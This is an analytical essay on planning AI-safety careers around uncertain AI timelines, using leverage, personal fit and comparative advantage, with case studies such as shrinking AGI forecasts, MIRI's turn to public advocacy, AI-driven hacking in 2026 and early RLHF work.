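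It's also hard to predict who will do well. Structured interviews, the best predictor in a 2022 reanalysis of hiring studies, have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance. The correlation is 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience. These figures cover only the first couple of years in a job, and longer forecasts are probably less accurate.

The table turns the 0.42 into rough multipliers. It assumes that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, which 80,000 Hours thinks usually fits the data better than a power law.

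| Kind of work | Share of output from the top tenth | Expected output at the 90th percentile of the test | Expected output at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jobs | 25% | 1.3 times average | 0.7 times average |
| Work with very unequal results | 50% | 1.7 times average | 0.4 times average |

Someone who tests very well for one ordinary job and very badly for another should expect to be about twice as productive in the first. In work such as research, the difference is about fourfold. Predicted fit can therefore outweigh a 1.4-fold leverage gap, which is the multiplier for early arrival after correcting for noise, but it can outweigh a threefold gap only in extreme cases.

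A track record is better evidence of personal fit than a forecast. 80,000 Hours found that scientists' early results predict their lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. People without a track record can start with a few hours of reading and conversations, then try a project of one to four weeks before committing to anything longer. But past success doesn't always transfer. 80,000 Hours describes a study in which star investment analysts tended to drop in the rankings after moving to another firm. A researcher who thrives at a large AI company might likewise do less well at a new organization preparing for the 2040s.

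### When the better person should leave a job to someone else

Personal fit compares a person with everyone who might take a job. People who coordinate with each other must also consider who else is available. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example with Carlie, Dave and two jobs. Each job needs only one person, so a second would add nothing.

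| Person | Impact in research | Impact in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

Carlie is better than Dave at both outreach and research. If she does the outreach and he does the research, they achieve 7 + 1 = 8 units. If they swap, they achieve 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do the research, because he gives up only 3 units by not doing outreach, while Carlie would give up 5. This holds even though Carlie would do the research twice as well as Dave, and Dave would achieve four times as much in outreach as in research.

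Leverage can reverse this. Suppose the research prepares for a discounted future, and they realize the research is worth four times as much as they thought. Carlie would now achieve 8 in research and Dave 4. With Carlie in research and Dave in outreach, the total is 8 + 4 = 12, compared with 7 + 4 = 11 if they swap. The better assignment changes once the research is worth more than three times their original estimate, because Carlie's advantage over Dave is then larger in research than in outreach.

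The example works only because each job has one opening and each person takes the other's choice into account. If outreach had room for both, both should do it, for a total of 11. If Dave insists on outreach, Carlie should do the research, since 2 is better than nothing.

Such clear cases do occur. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt each considered running the organization or earning money to fund it. Todd would have been the better chief executive and Matt the higher earner, so the choice was easy, even though Todd might have had more impact as a donor if he had been deciding alone.

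*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* warns that two people rarely compete for the same two jobs, and that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps. It argues that people consider what they can supply and forget demand. In an animal welfare example from *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a biologist who is also a good activist should normally research meat substitutes and leave activism to others, but should become an activist if the world has plenty of such researchers and too few activists.

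Someone who can't compare every candidate for every job can still ask a hiring manager how good the next-best applicant is and what that applicant would do if rejected. If that applicant is nearly as good and has no other way to contribute, taking the job adds little.

### One degree, four answers

tlevin of Coefficient Giving considers a two-year policy degree that brings a 40% gain from 2029 through 2036. That gain makes up for the two lost years only if the later period counts at least 2.5 times as much as those two years.

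tlevin starts with a single date. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the student gives up two years and improves the next five, a ratio of exactly 2.5. Then tlevin replaces the date with a spread of possible dates, and the degree barely wins. The spread gives some weight to the years from 2034 to 2036, which a single date in 2033 treats as worthless.

The next versions weight each period by its share of the important decisions, and then by leverage as well.

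| What counts | 2027–2028 | 2029–2036 | Total without the degree | Total with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years before a single date in 2033 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of important decisions | 15 | 45 | 60 | 63 |
| The same share, adjusted for leverage | 43.5 | 43.5 | 87 | 61 |

In the last row, the degree would have to make its holder twice as effective to be worthwhile. If the early multiplier were 1.4 instead of 3, a 47% gain would be enough, so a 40% gain would fall only slightly short.

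At that point, the decision depends more on the student than on the timeline. If employers won't consider someone for the jobs they want without a master's, the degree could easily more than double their impact. The calculation also assumes that students achieve nothing while studying, but even with the full leverage adjustment, a part-time student who kept up 60% of their usual work would break even.

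tlevin is on a four-year leave from a master's program and probably won't return, but doesn't think everyone should skip the degree. A degree is more flexible than research aimed at late arrival. The research has to guess what AI development will look like by then, whereas a graduate can adapt.

### Ord's book

In his essay for Forethought, Ord considers the larger bet of writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have real impact. That includes planning, winning a contract, writing, publication, and another year or more for readers to act on it. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He had worried that there was too little time even for *The Precipice*, his earlier book on existential risk, but he finished it in time, and people who now work on those risks tell him it inspired them.

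The 80% doesn't include the extra value of working directly on the problem while few others do. To beat direct work, the book must be better by a factor of at least:

leverage multiplier for direct work now ÷ chance that the book is in time

| Leverage multiplier for direct work now | Book has a 20% chance of being too late | Book has a 50% chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
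| 1.4 | 1.75 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 6 |

Ord guessed that a long project remains a person's best option about half the time after they consider timelines. At his own 20%, this implies that for about half of the people with such a project, it beats their quick alternative by a factor of 1.75 or 3.75, depending on the multiplier. He says it isn't unusual for a person's best option to be several times better than their second best. That is plausible for writing, where results are very unequal, and it explains why a book can remain the best option after an adjustment that rules out a degree with a 40% gain. But his examples all succeeded: *The Precipice*, the charitable pledge organization Giving What We Can, and the field of AI governance that Allan Dafoe set out to found. People whose long projects failed would probably guess lower than half.

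### Same beliefs, different plans

Two people who agree about everything, including when AI will arrive, can still be right to prepare for different dates. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd pointed out that a student who has just started college might not graduate before 2029. After ten years of working their way up in government, the same person might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much.

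Leverage falls during those years, so Todd recommends aiming for the point where rising ability and falling leverage cross. Strictly, impact peaks when the yearly percentage growth in ability slows to match the yearly percentage decline in leverage.

Suppose a senior researcher at an AI company is now ten times as able as a student. Suppose also that by the late 2030s the researcher will be 1.5 times as able as they are now, and the student will be ten times as able as they are now. Both accept tlevin's leverage-weighted shares of 44% before 2029 and 13% after 2036.

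| Person | Ability now | Ability in the late 2030s | Impact if they aim at the years before 2029 | Impact if they aim at the years after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | 10 | 15 | 440 | 195 |
| Student | 1 | 10 | 44 | 130 |

Given these shares, anyone who expects to become more than about 3.4 times as able should prepare for late arrival, so the researcher should prepare for early arrival and the student for late arrival. But the threshold is uncertain. Correcting the multipliers for a typical error of a factor of three lowers it below 1, in which case even the researcher should prepare for late arrival, while the evidence from November 2026 for early arrival raises it again. Wherever the threshold lies, the student has more reason than the researcher to prepare for late arrival.

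The student can enter the field before then, since a job on today's problems can also teach skills. Senior officials have even more reason than the researcher to act soon, because an election or retirement may end their influence. For funders, Forethought puts the greatest leverage against AI takeover closer to 2035. People who run offices, hire staff or manage accounts have less need to plan around a particular date, since organizations need them whenever AI arrives. Todd says many organizations name this kind of work as their biggest gap.

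Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on early arrival, but a footnote to his comment on Forethought's essay narrows this to most of the labor supply, weighted by quality. This leaves room for many students to do something else.

A person's training also affects which problem they should work on. Greg Lewis trained as a doctor, concluded that he could do more good in other work, and became a researcher on biological risks. 80,000 Hours thinks someone with a medical background may be right to work on pandemics even if they consider AI more dangerous, because few others in their community have that training.

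### Advice to everyone at once

A public recommendation reaches both the researcher and the student. If there is one of each, telling both to prepare for early arrival produces 440 + 44 = 484 units of impact, and telling both to prepare for late arrival produces 195 + 130 = 325. An adviser who can give only one message should therefore choose early arrival. But if the researcher prepares for early arrival and the student for late arrival, they produce 440 + 130 = 570, about 18% more. Crowding makes the single message even worse, because each additional person preparing for the same scenario adds less.

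80,000 Hours used to tell people to build flexible skills and keep their options open, which is sensible for one person who doesn't know what the world will need. It now says this advice encouraged people to go into consulting and software engineering when they could have become experts in the most pressing problems.

80,000 Hours has since moved its focus to AI risk and acknowledges that it is "taking a bet" that might not pay off. Many readers may make the same bet because of it, so an error in its forecast would affect all their careers at once. Advice about shortages has a similar problem, because a shortage can end while people are still training to fill it. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests asking whether a shortage will last before responding to it.

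Advisers could reduce these errors by publishing their reasoning along with their conclusions. Under a rule such as "aim late if you expect to become several times more able", the student and the researcher would reach different answers, and readers could adjust the multiple when forecasts change.

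## Cases in which a discounted scenario came true

Forecasts have changed a great deal since people began dividing their effort between AI scenarios, and a few scenarios that once got little work have at least partly happened. These cases come closest to testing leverage reasoning, but they count against it only if that reasoning caused the neglect.

### What counts as a case

A convincing case needs four things:

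- Before the event, on a known date, someone said that the scenario deserved little effort.
- Evidence from the time shows that it got little.
- The scenario then happened, or enough of it to matter.
- People neglected it because they thought work on it would achieve little. If they only thought it was unlikely, they made a forecasting mistake, and could have made it without ever thinking about leverage.

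Even a case with all four doesn't prove that the discount was wrong, because people who discount a future for its low leverage aren't predicting that it won't happen. They are mistaken only if earlier work on that future would have done more good than what they did instead, and nobody can observe that directly.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether discounting a scenario was a mistake. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, a forum writer asked in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* why the field had no plans ready for public attention. One reply pointed out that "we ended up in one possible world" and that the field could have prepared wrongly for many others. In another forum discussion, a commenter described a history that seemed just as plausible, in which ChatGPT convinced policymakers that AI was safe and easy to align and no respected scientist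 publicly disagreed. People who had spent years preparing for a wave of concern would then have seemed to have wasted their time.

Searches for cases also start from events that happened, because few people write retrospectives about neglected scenarios that are still hypothetical.

### Early arrival through language models

The best-documented change since 2020 is in forecasts of when AI will match people at most tasks, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each group below used its own definition of AGI.

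| Group | When they forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | 2020 | About 50 years away |
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | February 2026 | 2033 |
| Published AI researchers | 2022 | 2060 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Superforecasters (people with excellent records on political questions) | 2022 | 2060 |
| Experts in the same tournament as the superforecasters | 2022 | 2046 |

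The tournament figures come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and the others from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The Metaculus median was seven years away in February 2026, after moving two years later over the previous year. People often describe the Metaculus change as a fall from about 50 years to about 5, which was the low point.

Some of the fall may reflect changes in who was forecasting. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes an easier Metaculus question on "weak" AGI, whose date moved from 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 while the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747. A forum writer also noticed that Metaculus's forecast rose from 2032 in November 2020 to 2036 about a year and a half later, just after 60 newcomers had enlarged the pool by about a fifth.

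The survey of AI researchers also shifted toward shorter timelines, and AI reached some milestones sooner than the researchers had predicted. In 2022 they expected that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027. According to 80,000 Hours, it could definitely do so by 2024. In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that "short timelines" used to mean 10 to 20 years, which is now what many people with long timelines expect.

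Transformative AI still hasn't arrived, so the scenario has come true only in that progress has been much faster than most forecasters expected. Those forecasters misjudged the probability of fast progress, and most of them weren't deciding how to spend effort on AI safety.

Within AI safety, arguments about leverage mostly favored prioritizing scenarios in which powerful AI arrives early. In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built with roughly existing techniques, though he gave it only a "reasonable chance (>10%)". He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI came within 15 years as it would if AI came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then.

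That multiplier would have protected people from a bad forecast. Suppose someone in 2020 accepted the median of 50 years and assumed a constant chance of AGI each year until it arrived. They would have given it a 19% chance of arriving within 15 years. Multiplying by ten would have led them to put 70% of their effort into preparing for AGI in that period, assuming logarithmic returns. If they had first corrected the multiplier for a typical error of a factor of three, it would have shrunk to about 1.9 and the share to 31%. This correction for the optimizer's curse would have hurt because the probability happened to be too low rather than too high.

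Some people discounted early AI arrival because they thought they had less leverage over it. In September 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, a Cambridge researcher wrote that it seemed plausible "we are just screwed on short timelines" and that somewhat longer ones were more tractable. The researcher had earlier defended choosing a university over an AI company, in *AI x-risk reduction*. A commenter replied that if the field kept growing at its current pace, AI arriving in 20 years might get almost 1,000 times as much total effort as AI arriving in five. The commenter settled on penalizing each decade of delay by a factor of about 10, and another guessed 3 to 5.

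This statement has a date and gives the right kind of reason, but it doesn't show neglect, because the researcher was arguing against colleagues who, in the researcher's view, already gave too much of their effort to the dates they found most likely. Others were undecided. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a forum writer asked readers whether to act as if timelines were short, because the writer and several colleagues were "very unsure" how the considerations balanced.

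### Public advocacy before 2023

The discounted scenario with the best evidence is that the public and politicians take the danger seriously once somebody explains it. On December 22, 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Katja Grace wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about extinction had historically "dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing AI down.

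She collected the reasons they gave for not trying to slow AI. They said it would be futile, since everyone would probably die a few years later anyway, and that it would mean convincing a huge number of people when even AI professors seemed impossible to convince. They also said that careful American companies would fall behind reckless ones elsewhere, and that campaigning would offend friends at AI companies whose goodwill mattered. She thought the field was applying a double standard, because it responded to enormous difficulties in alignment research with enormous efforts but treated the difficulties of slowing AI as reasons not to try.

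She also argued that slowing a valuable technology would not be radical. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning, without explicitly agreeing to hold back.

Futility and the difficulty of persuasion both concern leverage, as did MIRI's reasons. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explains that the organization long had much more hope in alignment research because an international agreement had seemed so obviously difficult to get and enforce. MIRI had spent most of its time on that research and on talking to technical audiences.

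Other evidence of low effort is less precise. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the AI safety movement has historically worked mostly behind the scenes. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that US AI safety still has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

The scenario then came true, and Bourgon lists what surprised MIRI in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their P(doom). Policymakers and the public also responded more sensibly than MIRI had expected. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI called public communication and policy its "new top priority".

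This case comes closest to meeting all four requirements. It also fits the earlier argument that low estimates go uncorrected because nobody works on the options at the bottom of a ranking. The response to a podcast interview and a magazine article was one of several developments that changed MIRI's mind, and trying an interview or an article sooner would have taken little effort. However, Bourgon's other reasons for the change include MIRI's falling hope for a technical solution, the unexpectedly impressive GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and public statements by prominent AI scientists. He also thinks that developments such as ChatGPT's release shifted opinion, and before then the same interview and article might have drawn little attention.

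Low leverage wasn't the only reason for the neglect. Around the end of 2020, Muehlhauser wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, hadn't prioritized many policy goals because of "sign uncertainty", meaning that it couldn't tell whether achieving a goal would help or harm. For example, strict regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. The chance of harm often made a goal's expected benefit too low for the funder to prioritize it.

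Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, reported that hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people had produced very little consensus, even on whether slower AI progress would be safer. People who don't know which changes would make AI safer have a good reason to hold back, regardless of how hard those changes would be to bring about.

The field was also better prepared than the forum writer thought. Replies to the post mention the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center that Jason Matheny founded in 2018, and journalism, videos and newsletters that began in 2017 and 2018. One commenter credits 20 years of groundwork for the statement on extinction and for the British government's funding of safety research. Another, from the Center for AI Safety, had expected a surge of interest in 2022 and switched from technical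 research to outreach before it came.

Starting late made advocacy harder. Leicht's *No More Neutral Experts* describes safety advocates in 2023 as working on a blank page, whereas politicians now arrive with opinions and advocates need allies and political capital. Some of the advocates who had politicians' attention in 2023 had nothing to ask for. One researcher at an AI company, surprised by how suddenly things changed, wished the community had had more "huge asks" ready.

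### AI-driven hacking in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, tests how well models can hack simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. On December 1, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave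 the models extra access at the start.

Real-world harm is harder to measure. The French technology site Clubic reported that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

With twice as many vulnerabilities and the same share exploited, more than 1,400 would be exploited in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. But the total number of vulnerabilities also grows when defenders use AI to find flaws before attackers do, so it doesn't measure damage.

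AI models clearly did get better at hacking quickly, but this is a poor example of neglect. The institute had a test network ready before any model could beat it, and companies and governments had ordinary reasons to work on security. The closest evidence of a discount is in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which lists cyberattacks among the public's mainstream worries about AI, along with job loss and mass surveillance. It reports that the safety community historically feared that addressing such worries would come at the expense of extinction risk, and might push extinction risk out of legislation altogether.

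That fear is about competition for attention rather than low leverage. It may also have been backwards, since the article suggests that lawmakers might consider extinction risk only because of these worries.

### Checks on concentrated power in the United States

The forum writer who asked why so many people had turned their attention to power concentration recalls that ten years ago, people who cared about the very long-run future mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. In explaining the shift, the writer says that American politics looks worse, citing a federal government that is unusually opposed to safety-focused AI laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

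The old discount was partly about leverage. The writer thought, and to some extent still thinks, that most attempts to shape the distant future "wash out" within years or centuries because later events undo them. Extinction is the obvious exception. If a dictatorship would eventually fall anyway, preventing it does less for the distant future than preventing extinction. AI weakens this argument because a dictatorship that relies on AI might never fall.

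This case is a weak test of the discount. The account of earlier priorities is one person's memory, and no dated statement supports it. The description of the federal government is a political judgment that many Americans would dispute. Worse conditions for preventing a seizure of power also don't mean that one has happened.

### Early bets that paid off

Christiano acted on his 2016 argument. From 2017 to 2020 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers they rate highly. He planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but his team took until 2019. Developers had the technique by the time language models became useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

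RLHF is the best example of early work on an unlikely scenario being ready when the scenario arrived, but people disagree about whether the work did good. A critic argued that RLHF made ChatGPT a success, and that ChatGPT set off a race that brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work as a necessary step toward harder alignment problems. He guessed that he had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, and thought that training on examples of good conversations would have made ChatGPT almost as successful.

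He also thinks somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. In the earlier formula for work that others would repeat, q was close to 1, so most of the benefit came from having the technique sooner.

While RLHF was being developed, MIRI tried a different approach, an engineering-heavy alignment program that began in 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the program had "largely failed". Someone who looked only at RLHF would conclude that early technical work is worthwhile.

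A case from outside AI shows that a short lead time can be enough. As the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its 27,000 nuclear weapons. The researchers showed their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation later that year to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser picked this case because it succeeded, to show what policy work can achieve. The foundations also acted when the danger was already visible, so they weren't betting on an unlikely future.

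### Discounted scenarios that haven't happened

Other scenarios, such as whole brain emulation, have stayed hypothetical, as people who gave them little effort would have expected. Hanson worked on emulation because he thought it got too little attention given how likely it was, but language models have come much further. Soares and Yudkowsky still hope that people will upload or otherwise enhance human minds and have those minds solve alignment. A reader of MIRI's strategy replied that uploading seems many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away.

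Federal legislation is another case. According to *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, many advocates believed that Congress would do nothing significant about AI soon. This made executive action appealing to people who thought time was short, even though only one party supported it. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and by early December 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a law regulating the most advanced AI.

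The forecast about Congress has been right so far, but it may have helped cause the outcome it predicted. Advocates who expect nothing from Congress spend less time finding sponsors in both parties, and bills without such sponsors are less likely to pass. Brain emulation doesn't become harder to build because Congress ignores it, so the discount is hardest to check in politics, where low effort can produce the outcome that seemed to justify it.

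### How often the discount errs

Nobody seems to have studied systematically how often discounted scenarios come true, and a handful of cases isn't enough to estimate the rate. Suppose people gave low priority to 20 independent scenarios, each with a true 10% chance of having happened by now. On average, two would have happened, and the chance of four or more is 13%, so seeing four happen would be only mild evidence that people had underestimated the probabilities. With only eight such scenarios, the chance of four or more would be 0.5%, so seeing four happen would be strong evidence.

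The surprises also aren't independent. Rapid progress in language models shortened the forecasts, frightened the public and produced models that can hack, so three of the four cases are closer to a single surprise with several consequences. People looking for other scenarios they may be neglecting could ask what else that progress leads to, instead of treating each scenario as a separate, unlikely event.

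A proper study would start from old priorities rather than recent events. Researchers could collect strategy documents from, say, 2015 to 2020 and list every scenario each one set aside, with the reason. People who hadn't seen the reasons could then judge which scenarios had happened and estimate what earlier work on each would have achieved. These estimates would be the least reliable part, because they require the same kind of guess as the original leverage estimates, though with more facts. MIRI's strategy updates and Muehlhauser's accounts of Open Philanthropy's grants contain enough reasons and dates to begin.
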